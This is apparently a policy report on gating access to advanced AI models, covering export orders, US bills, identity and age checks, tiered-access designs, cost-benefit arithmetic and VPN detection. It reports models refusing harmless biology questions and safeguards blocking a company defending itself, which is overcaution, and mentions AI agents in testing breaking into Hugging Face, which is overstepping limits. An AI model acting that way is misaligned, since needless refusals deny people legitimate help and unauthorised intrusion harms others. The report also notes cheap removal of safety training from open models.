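A genuine driver's licence with a matching selfie may not establish citizenship, because American states also issue licences to foreign residents. A passport shows citizenship, but export rules generally treat permanent residents of the United States as US persons even though they carry foreign passports. Anthropic's description of the order refers only to "foreign nationals", so it is unclear whether the order covers permanent residents.

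Anthropic had begun asking for identity documents only two months earlier, and only from some users. To keep Fable running for Americans, it would have needed proof of nationality from almost all Fable users. The company said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Businesses that had built Claude into their own software faced the same problem with their staff. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that could call the two models and work out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could use the models, directly or indirectly. An employee who had never opened Claude might still be using it through a sales program that sends text to the API. Anthropic couldn't work this out for its customers. Employers know more about their staff, but they have to obey US laws against discrimination based on citizenship.

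On July 1, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had allowed the models to return. Anthropic restored them that day, 19 days after the order. The episode created no permanent duty to check nationality, and Fable's successors are on general sale without such a check. But it gave providers a practical reason to collect proof of nationality in advance, because a provider that already had it could obey a similar order without cutting off its American customers.

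### Bills in Congress

Five bills before Congress deal with advanced AI models or people who copy them. None is known to require AI companies to identify their users.

Two of the bills respond to distillation campaigns that American companies have traced to China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would have the State Department identify foreign companies and people who extract the abilities of a closed American model without permission. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, would assign this task to the Commerce Department. Both bills would have the government publish a list of offenders. It could also freeze their assets and put them on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The House bill as introduced leaves these penalties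 to officials' judgement, while the BLADE Act makes them mandatory unless the President grants a waiver.

Neither bill requires providers to check anyone's identity, but both give legal weight to any checks that providers choose to run. Unauthorised extraction counts as an attack if it bypasses the owner's identity verification or geographic limits, or if it uses false credentials. Breaking contract terms that forbid training another model on the answers is also enough. A provider that never asks for identity documents could therefore still rely on its terms of service.

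Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects to this reliance on terms of service. These private contracts vary by company, change often, and can forbid conduct that poses little security risk. Maldonado wants Congress to target deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. Identity checks would then probably matter more, because a user who passes one under a false name leaves good evidence of fraud.

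Both bills also cover the "fraudulent account network provider", a foreign business that knowingly supplies accounts to users whom the model's owner excludes because they are in places such as China. Many access resellers would fit this definition, though American ones would not. The definition exempts anyone who merely disguises a user's location so that people in those countries can use the internet for free expression. This seems to protect the operators of VPNs and Tor relays, as long as they don't also supply the accounts.

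The BLADE Act's definition of a "United States person" includes anyone located in the United States. A Chinese student in Boston would therefore count as a US person, even though the June order shut such students out of Fable.

The three other bills regulate models and their developers. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan would have to cover matters such as risk thresholds, outside testing and the protection of model weights, but it would not have to cover customers. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists three sets of regulations that the government would have to write within 180 days, and none concerns customers. The developers themselves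 would have to join a public register and disclose who ultimately owns them, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up tests for advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The article mentions no duty to identify users, but it is short and could easily have left out a clause in a long bill.

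Regulators could also impose such a duty later. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would require it to meet government safety standards. Officials might decide that a model with dangerous cyber abilities is acceptable only if the company checks its customers.

The BLADE Act may have the quickest route into law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were circulating a revised version for possible inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing.

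| Bill | Duty to identify users | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | None in the text as introduced | The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved it unanimously |
| BLADE Act | None | With the U.S. Senate Banking Committee since August 5 |
| FRONTIER Act | None in the July version's rules on risk plans; none known in the revision | Trahan is promoting the revision without her original Republican partner, Jay Obernolte |
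| MONITOR Act | None known | New bill in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | None known | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends, on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Its supporters would then have to introduce it again.

### Age checks for AI companions

The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), or GUARD Act, would go further on age by banning people under 18 from using AI companions and requiring companies to check the age of everyone who uses them. As first written, it would have required an account and an age check for every general chatbot. Anyone in the United States who wanted to use ChatGPT would have had to show that they were an adult or be treated as a minor.

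Senators narrowed the bill before the Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026, as Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported. The account and age-check requirements now apply only to a chatbot that simulates a continuing relationship or an emotional interaction with the user. To be covered, the chatbot must also show affection, respond to emotional disclosures, or present itself as a lasting character or social being. A virtual girlfriend app clearly qualifies. A general assistant is harder to classify because many people confide in one, and a court might have to decide whether its replies simulate an emotional interaction.

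A company covered by the bill would have to freeze its existing accounts on the day the law took effect and reopen each one only after an age check. It would also have to check new users' ages when they signed up and repeat the check periodically. Each violation could cost up to $250,000.

A user could prove their age with a government ID, or the chatbot company could rely on a bank, app store or operating system maker that had already seen one. In those cases the chatbot company might learn only that the user is an adult. Typing in a date of birth would not be enough by itself. A company also could not treat someone as an adult just because they share an IP address or device with one. This is a sensible precaution in homes where parents and children use the same connection.

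The bill would let companies collect only the minimum data they need to establish that someone is an adult. They could keep it no longer than reasonably necessary and could not sell it or pass it on. They could hire an outside firm to run the checks, but not one from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Senator Alex Padilla voted for the bill but still had concerns about data security. The Software and Information Industry Association opposed it, partly because of the privacy risks of collecting IDs on a large scale.

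The bill has been ready for the full Senate since May 11 and appears to be still waiting for a vote. Its requirements would start 180 days after it became law. It would not help a provider decide who should get a model with dangerous cyber abilities, since most people who might misuse one are adults.

### Real names in China and data limits in Europe

China comes closest to a general real-name rule for AI. Since January 2023, its regulations on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text, images, sound and video, have required providers to verify users' real identities. They can do this with a mobile phone number, a national ID number or a state digital identity service. Providers may not let unverified users publish through the service.

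The real-name requirement in China's deep synthesis regulations still applies to generative AI services, although some accounts of Chinese law have described it as abandoned. In April 2023 Chinese regulators proposed separate rules for these services that would have repeated the requirement, but the final version, in force since August 2023, left it out. China's Cybersecurity Law also has its own real-name requirement for services such as messaging and online publishing.

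A phone number is often enough to meet China's identity requirement, because Chinese phone companies already know whose it is. Someone in Hangzhou who signs up for a chatbot with a local number may hand over less information than an American who applies for Daybreak, but the Chinese government can probably identify the Hangzhou user more easily. China's rules cover services offered to the public, not open-weight models that people run at home.

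The European Union's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits what a company may collect. The company must have a specific purpose and can collect only the data that purpose requires, a principle called data minimisation. If it only needs to know that a user is over 18, a copy of a passport is hard to justify when a simpler proof would do. The company must also delete data it no longer needs.

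The law is stricter about selfie checks. A template of someone's face, made to identify them, is biometric data, and companies generally may not process it without the person's explicit consent unless another narrow exception applies. People must be free to refuse consent, so a company that offers no alternative to a face scan may struggle to show that its users had a real choice.

European regulators are also wary of copied identity documents. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers it generally inappropriate for a company to ask for a copy of an ID card when someone requests their own data, unless the copy is strictly necessary, because it creates a security risk. Access to a powerful AI model is a different situation, but the company would face a similar question about whether it needs the copy.

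The EU's AI Act contains no general duty to identify the users of a model. Banks can justify identity checks by citing laws that require them, but an AI company usually has to justify a check by the danger it is meant to prevent. That is easier to do for a tool that writes working attacks on software than for an ordinary chatbot.

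## Which capabilities justify which level of check?

Before a provider can decide how strict a check each danger justifies, it has to decide what the check will cover. It can require a check for certain topics, require one for the whole model, or keep its usual restrictions and lift them only for verified people with a good reason. This choice largely determines how many people have to prove their identity.

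### What the published designs restrict

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes restricting topics to deal with questions that are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A vaccine researcher needs to know which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus to escape those antibodies. A model that receives only the text cannot verify who is asking, and an attacker can easily invent a reassuring story.

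Wybitul proposes that experts break a field into small topics and assign each one a risk rating and a check. In pathogen biology, for example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The model refuses questions on a restricted topic until the user has passed the relevant check. This also makes it harder to get around a restriction by splitting a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, because the sensitive pieces need credentials too.

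*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) also sorts biology by topic, but adds a category that almost no one could access. It covers a tiny amount of material, such as how to obtain live dangerous pathogens or get past DNA order screening. Developers would remove this material from the training data, and models would refuse questions about it from everyone except researchers testing whether the removal had worked. A middle category, which includes general methods for engineering viruses, would be open to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. Everything else, including general questions about alarming subjects such as bioweapons, would be open to everyone.

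In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose restricting access to whole systems. In the lowest tier, for learning, people could use deliberately limited systems anonymously. The middle tier, for research and development, would add registration, proof of identity and monitoring as systems became more capable. The most powerful systems would be reserved for vetted organisations and researchers, and the operator would log their use.

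To place a system, a regulator would rate it from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of misuse in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_consequence, T_use)

A modest model could therefore reach the top tier if it runs for long periods with authority to act by itself. Any frontier model would also be in the top tier, whatever people use it for. A student who pays for Claude Fable 5.2 to get help with essays would lose access to it.

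Differential access is a cybersecurity strategy that starts with the people a provider most wants to help. The provider rates a model's cyber skills, then rates possible users on how much other people depend on them and how well they could use the model and protect it from theft. The maker of a widely used operating system might get the model with almost no safeguards. An independent security researcher might get a version that can demonstrate a flaw but won't plan a whole attack, and the general public would get the ordinary safeguards.

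Water utilities and hospitals fit this scheme badly because they are critical but may lack the staff to use a powerful model or keep it safe. A government or another trusted operator could keep the model and run test attacks for them. They would then learn their weaknesses without giving their staff access to the model.

For specialised biology tools, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, combines a risk level for each tool with criteria for judging whether a user is legitimate. But a fixed risk level can mislead. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) rates protein design as a moderate risk by itself but a higher one when the user can also have DNA made, or has a laboratory that runs experiments automatically. A provider that looks only at the topic of a question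 would miss the higher risk.

| Design | What it restricts | Who gets the most restricted part | Who sorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wybitul | Topics within a model | People with a professional certificate | The provider, with experts in the field |
| Marshall and colleagues | Topics in biology | Almost nobody; verified scientists get the middle category | Developers, ideally using shared definitions |
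| Toh and Jain | Whole systems | Vetted organisations and researchers | An independent body |
| Differential access | Cyber abilities | Defenders whom many others depend on | The developer |
| NTI | Biology tools | Users who meet criteria for legitimacy | Platforms that provide or host the tools |

OpenAI's Daybreak programme and Anthropic's security tiers resemble differential access, while the filters on Fable restrict topics. No leading provider has adopted anything as strict as Toh and Jain's top tier for its general-purpose models.

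### How a request reaches a tier

A system that restricts topics has to classify each request, look up which checks the user has passed and decide how to respond. Wybitul would classify the model's answer as the model writes it, which can catch a dangerous answer to a harmless-looking question.

The most secure approach is to train separate models, so that the public one lacks the restricted knowledge. But a provider might have to maintain dozens of versions. Wybitul also sketches a design, still theoretical, in which a single model keeps each restricted subject in its own module. Software would detect when a module switched on and stop the answer if the user lacked permission. An attacker who kept the module off would lose access to the knowledge inside it.

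A more practical option is a classifier, a separate program that checks both the prompts and the model's answers. One model can then serve every tier, as the model behind Fable and Mythos does. Classifiers have to be fast, so they are often weaker than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the difference.

The system's response can depend on how confident the classifier is. Wybitul suggests refusing when an answer almost certainly falls in a restricted category, and telling the user which check would unlock it. In a borderline case, the system could let the model finish its answer, then log and review it before the user sees it.

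Even a strict identity check doesn't help when a classifier misses a dangerous request, because the user is never asked to verify. If the classifier flags a harmless request, an honest user has to verify or go without an answer. Verifying is usually the smaller loss, and most people would need to do it only once. But if the classifier puts a harmless question in a category closed to everyone, verifying won't get the user an answer.

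Checks on a narrow topic interrupt few queries. Using data on how people use Claude, Wybitul estimates that 0.85% of queries concern pathogens, so even a crude system that required a check for all of them would interrupt less than 1% of queries. For comparison, one set of Anthropic's filters wrongly refused about 0.5%. A larger share of people would eventually face a check, since most people send many queries.

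Marshall and colleagues measured both kinds of error in 52 models. They asked 398 questions that a model should refuse from an unverified user and 144 that it should answer for anyone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted questions, more than any other model, but it also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones. Many of the harmless questions were deliberately close to the boundary, so a typical biologist would probably see fewer wrong refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the restricted questions.

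These error rates can change within weeks. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its rate on the harmless ones barely changed. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the restricted questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over the same period. A provider can evidently reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, but its safeguards can also weaken without announcement.

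The models also tended to miss the same things. Most models answered every question on one restricted topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons. If a provider's classifier also missed that topic, an identity check triggered by the classifier would not protect it.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose N people apply for a capability, and a share q of them are malicious. A check stops a share s of the malicious applicants, but a share d of those it stops get an equivalent capability elsewhere. Each malicious user would otherwise do harm worth H. Every honest applicant pays c in fees and time, and a share f of them wrongly fail the check and lose something worth v. Checking pays when

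N·q·s·(1−d)·H > N·(1−q)·(c + f·v)

The left side is the harm that the check prevents, and the right side is what it costs honest people.

In this example, 100,000 people apply, and one in 10,000 is malicious (q = 0.0001). The check stops 60% of the malicious applicants (s = 0.6), and half of those it stops go elsewhere (d = 0.5). Each honest applicant pays $5, and 3% of them wrongly fail and lose $200. These numbers are not estimates of real conditions, though the $5 is plausible because Wybitul puts the fee for an ID check at under $2 per user.

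With these numbers there are ten malicious applicants. The check stops six, but three of the six go elsewhere, so it prevents harm worth 3H. The 99,990 honest applicants lose an average of $11 each ($5 plus 3% of $200), or about $1.1 million altogether. The check therefore pays if each malicious user would do more than about $367,000 of harm. N appears on both sides and cancels, so the threshold depends only on the other quantities:

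H > (1−q)·(c + f·v) / (q·s·(1−d))

The table shows the break-even harm and the net benefit of the check for different values of d and H. The other numbers stay the same.

| Share who go elsewhere (d) | Break-even H | Net benefit if H = $10,000 | If H = $1 million | If H = $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $183,000 | −$1.04 million | +$4.9 million | +$599 million |
| 0.5 | $367,000 | −$1.07 million | +$1.9 million | +$299 million |
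| 0.9 | $1.8 million | −$1.09 million | −$0.5 million | +$59 million |
| 0.99 | $18.3 million | −$1.10 million | −$1.04 million | +$4.9 million |

If the worst likely misuse is a $10,000 fraud, the check costs more than it saves even when nobody can go elsewhere. If the fraud is $1 million, the check saves more than it costs as long as fewer than about 82% of the people it stops go elsewhere. At $100 million, it saves more than it costs even if 99% do.

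This is why one check for every capability is hard to justify. Suppose the 100,000 applicants are among a chatbot's 10 million users, and the provider checks all 10 million to stop the same ten people. The cost and the break-even harm would both rise a hundredfold, to about $110 million and $36.7 million. Nearly all of the extra cost would fall on people who never wanted the dangerous capability.

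The same arithmetic can compare levels of check. Suppose a stricter review stops 90% of malicious applicants but costs $30 and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones. Closing the capability to everyone stops all ten malicious applicants but costs every honest one the full $200. If half of the malicious people still go elsewhere in each case, each policy is best for some range of harm.

| Policy | Average loss per honest applicant | Malicious applicants stopped, including those who go elsewhere | Best policy when H is |
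|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | $0 | 0 of 10 | Below $367,000 |
| ID check | $11 | 6 of 10 | $367,000 to $1.9 million |
| Stricter review | $40 | 9 of 10 | $1.9 million to $32 million |
| Closed to everyone | $200 | 10 of 10 | Above $32 million |

A stricter review is justified if stopping three more people is worth its extra cost, which here is $29 per honest applicant. When the potential harm is high enough, even the one malicious applicant in ten who would pass the review is too many. This supports closing one category of capabilities to almost everyone, as Marshall and colleagues propose, especially since few honest people need those capabilities.

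q and H are the hardest numbers to estimate. If one applicant in 100,000 were malicious instead of one in 10,000, the break-even harm for the ID check would rise from $367,000 to $3.7 million. H is an average that includes failed attempts. If one attempt in 100,000 caused a disaster costing $1 trillion, H would be $10 million, but nobody can directly measure a probability that small.

H should also include only the harm that the model adds to what a person could do without it. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks related to making viruses. In another study, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Newer models may help more in the laboratory. For now, the added harm is easier to demonstrate when a computer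 can do the whole job, as in many cyberattacks, although the worst outcomes in biology are much more harmful.

### How open-weight models change the calculation

The value of d depends heavily on how soon people can get the same ability from an open-weight model. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models in the first five months of 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap may since have narrowed. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese report on work by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, puts most open-weight models two to six months behind at release. The strongest one in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier.

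In cybersecurity the gap is somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result that puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tests.

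How far open models appear to lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions. If so, an attacker with a new problem would get less help from an open-weight model than its public scores suggest.

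If the gap in cyber skills stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could match Claude Mythos 5.2 between March and June 2027. Until then, someone who fails Anthropic's check can't download an equivalent, so d is fairly low, but it then rises quickly. For a capability with H at $1.5 million and the costs in the last table, a stricter review is the best policy when d is 0.2, an ID check is enough when d is 0.5, and the provider should open the capability to everyone by the time d reaches 0.9. Providers should therefore review their tiers whenever a strong open-weight model appears, and sometimes relax them.

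A temporary gate can still do lasting good. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. If software companies use a restricted model to find and fix their flaws, an attacker who gets a similar model six months later will find fewer of them. This works less well in biology, where society can't fix its weaknesses with a software update. It also fails when users are slow to install updates. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A gate on closed models alone does little to prevent that kind of attack.

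People can also easily get answers to many restricted biology questions from another model. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions they tested, and that adding five more models raised the total only to 388. They recorded whether a model gave a substantive answer but did not grade its accuracy, so someone who needs reliable help with a difficult experiment may still lose a lot by switching to a weaker model. Specialised biology tools are also widely available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools were fully open source.

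Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) notes that the files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that one recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model on a common index. But people can pay a hosting company to run the large models. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it resembled. A hosting company could check its customers' identities, but it doesn't have to follow Anthropic's or OpenAI's tiers.

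Open-weight models also tend to have weaker safeguards. AISI found that these safeguards hardly hindered its tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Even if the safeguards were stronger, they might not last long. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from an earlier open-weight model.

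Honest users go elsewhere too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face asked closed models for help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Hugging Face used a Chinese GLM model instead. For a company under attack, a refusal can cost far more than $200. If v were $20,000 in the first example, the break-even harm would rise to about $20 million. Vetting defenders before an emergency reduces this cost because they then have access when they need it.

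Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, since a skilled defender such as Hugging Face can make good use of an open model, while a hospital may get no benefit and face better-equipped attackers.

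Governments could keep d low by restricting the release of dangerous weights, as Toh and Jain recommend for their top tier. They concede that weights leak and that developers in some countries will publish anyway. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing closed models doesn't yet cover open ones.

### Objections to tiered access

A verified identity doesn't show intent, and Marshall and colleagues list the difficulty of verifying intent among the main obstacles to opening their middle category to scientists. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) offers one reply. It accepts that more passports and bank relationships don't make a person more trustworthy, but points out that they make a false identity harder to build and give investigators someone to hold accountable. But the threat of prosecution will do little to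 deter a foreign intelligence service or someone who expects to die in an attack.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) treats identity as only one layer of protection against biological misuse. Research institutions vouch for their members, software screens the biological sequences a model produces, and the provider looks for activity that doesn't match a scientist's stated research. Screening and monitoring can catch someone with valid credentials. They matter most for insiders, who Chan and colleagues warn can bypass verification. An institution's recommendation may even make an insider look safer.

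Tiers can also favour large institutions, which can supply certificates, references and a security team more easily than an independent researcher can. An average failure rate hides this difference. If 3% of honest applicants wrongly fail, the rate might be 30% for a tenth of honest applicants and zero for the rest. Wybitul notes that some countries don't issue the certificates a check might require, and suggests manual approval for researchers there. NTI asks for transparent criteria that platforms apply consistently. Anthropic's lowest security tier already accepts individuals with a photo ID, so providers don't have to exclude them at that level. The objection is harder to answer for the highest tiers, because the provider also has to consider whether an applicant can protect the model from theft.

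Most providers also decide for themselves how dangerous their models are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The policies often said that a company "may consider" an important step, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its word. The scores cover written commitments as of 2025, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

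The decision rule shows why self-assessment is a problem. Most of H falls on strangers, while the provider loses sales when a check annoys or rejects customers. The provider therefore has an incentive to make its checks too weak, except where it fears a scandal or a lawsuit. Some companies in the study also measured risk relative to their competitors. That is reasonable for one company, since a check achieves less if a rival offers the same capability freely. But if every company reasons this way, each one that relaxes its checks gives the others a reason to relax theirs.

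Toh and Jain want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to set the tiers. It could weigh the harm to strangers and apply the same rules to rival companies. But it would be slower and would depend on still-immature methods for testing models. To set a sensible threshold, it would also need to know how many honest applicants each provider wrongly rejects, a figure providers don't normally publish.

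## What happens when a user connects through Tor or a VPN?

AI providers' rules mostly concern where a user is, not how the user connects. A VPN user in a supported country can often use ChatGPT or Claude normally, though security filters sometimes reject the connection. Someone who uses a VPN to hide that they are in an unsupported country may have access for a year and then lose the account without warning. Tor users are easier to recognise than VPN users.

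### What the providers' rules say

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where it offers its API. People who use its services from any other country may have their accounts blocked or suspended, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. OpenAI also blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country. As a result, travellers may be unable to log in while abroad and sometimes still get an error after they return home.

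Every new Anthropic user needs a phone number from a supported country and must be physically in one, according to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*. The company doesn't accept internet phone numbers and allows at most three accounts per number. A Claude account is therefore rarely strictly anonymous, since the phone company often knows who owns the number.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require users to follow the company's supported regions policy and forbid them to bypass its protective measures. The rules on permitted use don't mention VPNs or Tor. Someone in Ohio who uses a VPN in a hotel probably breaks no rule, but someone in Hong Kong who uses one to appear to be in Singapore breaks the regional policy. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives legal, regulatory and security risks as the reasons for excluding some places.

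OpenAI and Anthropic both treat VPNs as a likely cause of connection problems. OpenAI's *Why am I getting "Sorry, you have been blocked" Error?* explains that a VPN can trigger a block by Cloudflare, which filters traffic to OpenAI's site, and advises users to turn the VPN off or wait. Anthropic's *I'm getting an API connection error. How can I fix it?* told customers to make sure they weren't using one. On Google's developer forum, a reply to kan_miian's *"Not currently available in your location" error* said that Google's systems may block data-centre addresses used by proxies, and that Google doesn't support using a proxy to get round regional restrictions.

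### What users report

Some VPNs work with Claude. *Best VPN for Claude in 2026* (Nikolic, 2026) lists several that passed Gizmodo's tests, although guides like this usually earn commission on the products they recommend. According to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* (WIRED, June 2026), people in China can generally use ChatGPT through a VPN if they also have a foreign phone number and payment method. The same precautions often fail with Claude, because Anthropic more actively closes accounts it thinks people in China control.

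In early October 2026, many Claude users in Hong Kong, which Anthropic doesn't serve, reported losing their accounts. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), a Russian article based on reporting by the South China Morning Post, describes one user who received an email from Anthropic mentioning "suspicious signals". Most of these users had signed up through addresses in Singapore. Anthropic had not announced a new policy on VPNs or said how many accounts it had closed.

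Russians were in a similar position. CNews found no comparable wave of complaints from them, but Kommersant's *Claude выпутывается из VPN* reported that some had also lost accounts, even with $200-a-month subscriptions. Appeals rarely succeeded.

Anthropic is probably most concerned about companies. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reported allegations that ByteDance and Ant Financial had accessed Claude through foreign subsidiaries, cloud services and VPNs. Individuals who want help with homework use some of the same tools, so measures against the companies can affect these individuals too.

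There is less evidence about Tor. Some users say on forums that ChatGPT's check that visitors are human reloads endlessly when they connect through Tor, but a few complaints can't show how often Tor works. No published study seems to systematically compare how AI providers treat Tor and ordinary connections.

### How a service recognises a disguised connection

Tor is the easiest tool to detect because the Tor Project, which maintains the software, publishes the addresses of the network's exit relays (the last relays in each chain).

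VPN companies don't usually publish their servers' addresses, but other companies compile lists of them. The compilers note which addresses belong to data centres and which have been used for spam or attacks. *Fair anonymity for the Tor network* (2014) cites BlockScript, which sold its raw blocklist for $12,000 a year. A residential proxy is harder to detect this way because its address belongs to an ordinary household.

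A provider can also compare the address with other things it knows about the user. Each of these signals has an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The address belongs to a data centre | VPN or proxy | An employer's VPN, or a program on a rented server |
| The address moves between continents within hours | The user is switching VPN servers | A VPN that picks its server automatically |
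| The device's clock doesn't match the address | The user is hiding their location | A traveller who hasn't changed the clock |
| The payment card comes from another country | Someone else is paying, or the address is false | A recent immigrant |
| The prompts are in another country's language | The address is false | An emigrant or a language student |

Roman Dushkin, the founder of a Russian consulting firm, told Kommersant that rapid jumps between countries are an obvious sign of a VPN. But in AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude*, a writer describes losing an account despite always connecting from the same Finnish address and paying with the writer's own Uzbek card. Anthropic, which serves both countries, cited only "unusual activity" and rejected the appeal within three days. The Finnish address and Uzbek card may have looked suspicious only in combination, but this is a guess.

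Shared addresses produce false alarms even when the people behind them behave no worse than anyone else. Suppose that on any day one user in 1,000 does something that gets an address blocked. If n people share the address, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If an IP address used by one person at home has a 0.1% chance of a bad record, the chance is 63% for a VPN server shared by 1,000 people and over 99% for one shared by 5,000. A busy server will therefore nearly always have a bad record, and a filter that blocks it will shut out thousands of people because of a few. Office networks have the same problem. In *Sorry You have Been Blocked By ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several people found that their work VPN was causing the block.

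Signals attached to an account can also flag many users wrongly, because most users are in supported countries. Suppose that 10,000 of a service's million users are in unsupported countries, and that a clock mismatch flags 90% of them and 2% of everyone else. The provider would flag 9,000 people correctly and 19,800 wrongly. If it flagged only users who also showed a second, unrelated mismatch with the same error rates, it would flag 8,100 correctly and 396 wrongly.

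In practice the signals are often related, so one harmless cause can set off several alarms. A Brazilian consultant who works in Berlin through her employer's VPN in Virginia may have a Brazilian card, a clock set to German time and an American IP address. Google's systems have apparently made mistakes even without a VPN. *Antigravity Account Access Blocked* reports a regional block on Google's programming tool, although the user was connecting from a steady US address.

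### The hidden marker in Claude Code

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic secretly collected one of these signals. Developers discovered in June that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, was marking some requests from users whose computers were set to Chinese time. This was much narrower than marking everyone in Asian time zones, which some accounts suggested Anthropic was doing.

The hidden code ran only if the user had told Claude Code to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's own. Customers of access resellers do this, as do some businesses that route requests through their own servers. The developer Thereallo (2026), who analysed the code, found that the text stayed normal on a computer without such a setting. Claude Code looked for the Shanghai and Urumqi time zones, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. It also checked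 whether the address appeared to belong to a reseller or a Chinese AI lab.

Claude Code recorded the result in the line that gives the model today's date. The Next Web (2026) reported that a Chinese time zone changed the dashes in the date to slashes, and that other matches replaced the apostrophe in "Today's" with one of three characters that look the same. A reseller's server hides its customers' addresses and devices from Anthropic, but it has to forward the prompt, so the marker could still reach Anthropic.

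Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed on X that the marker was an experiment Anthropic started in March to combat unauthorised resellers and distillation. Ars Technica (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed it by early July. Shihipar's post is the main first-hand confirmation, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a full account.

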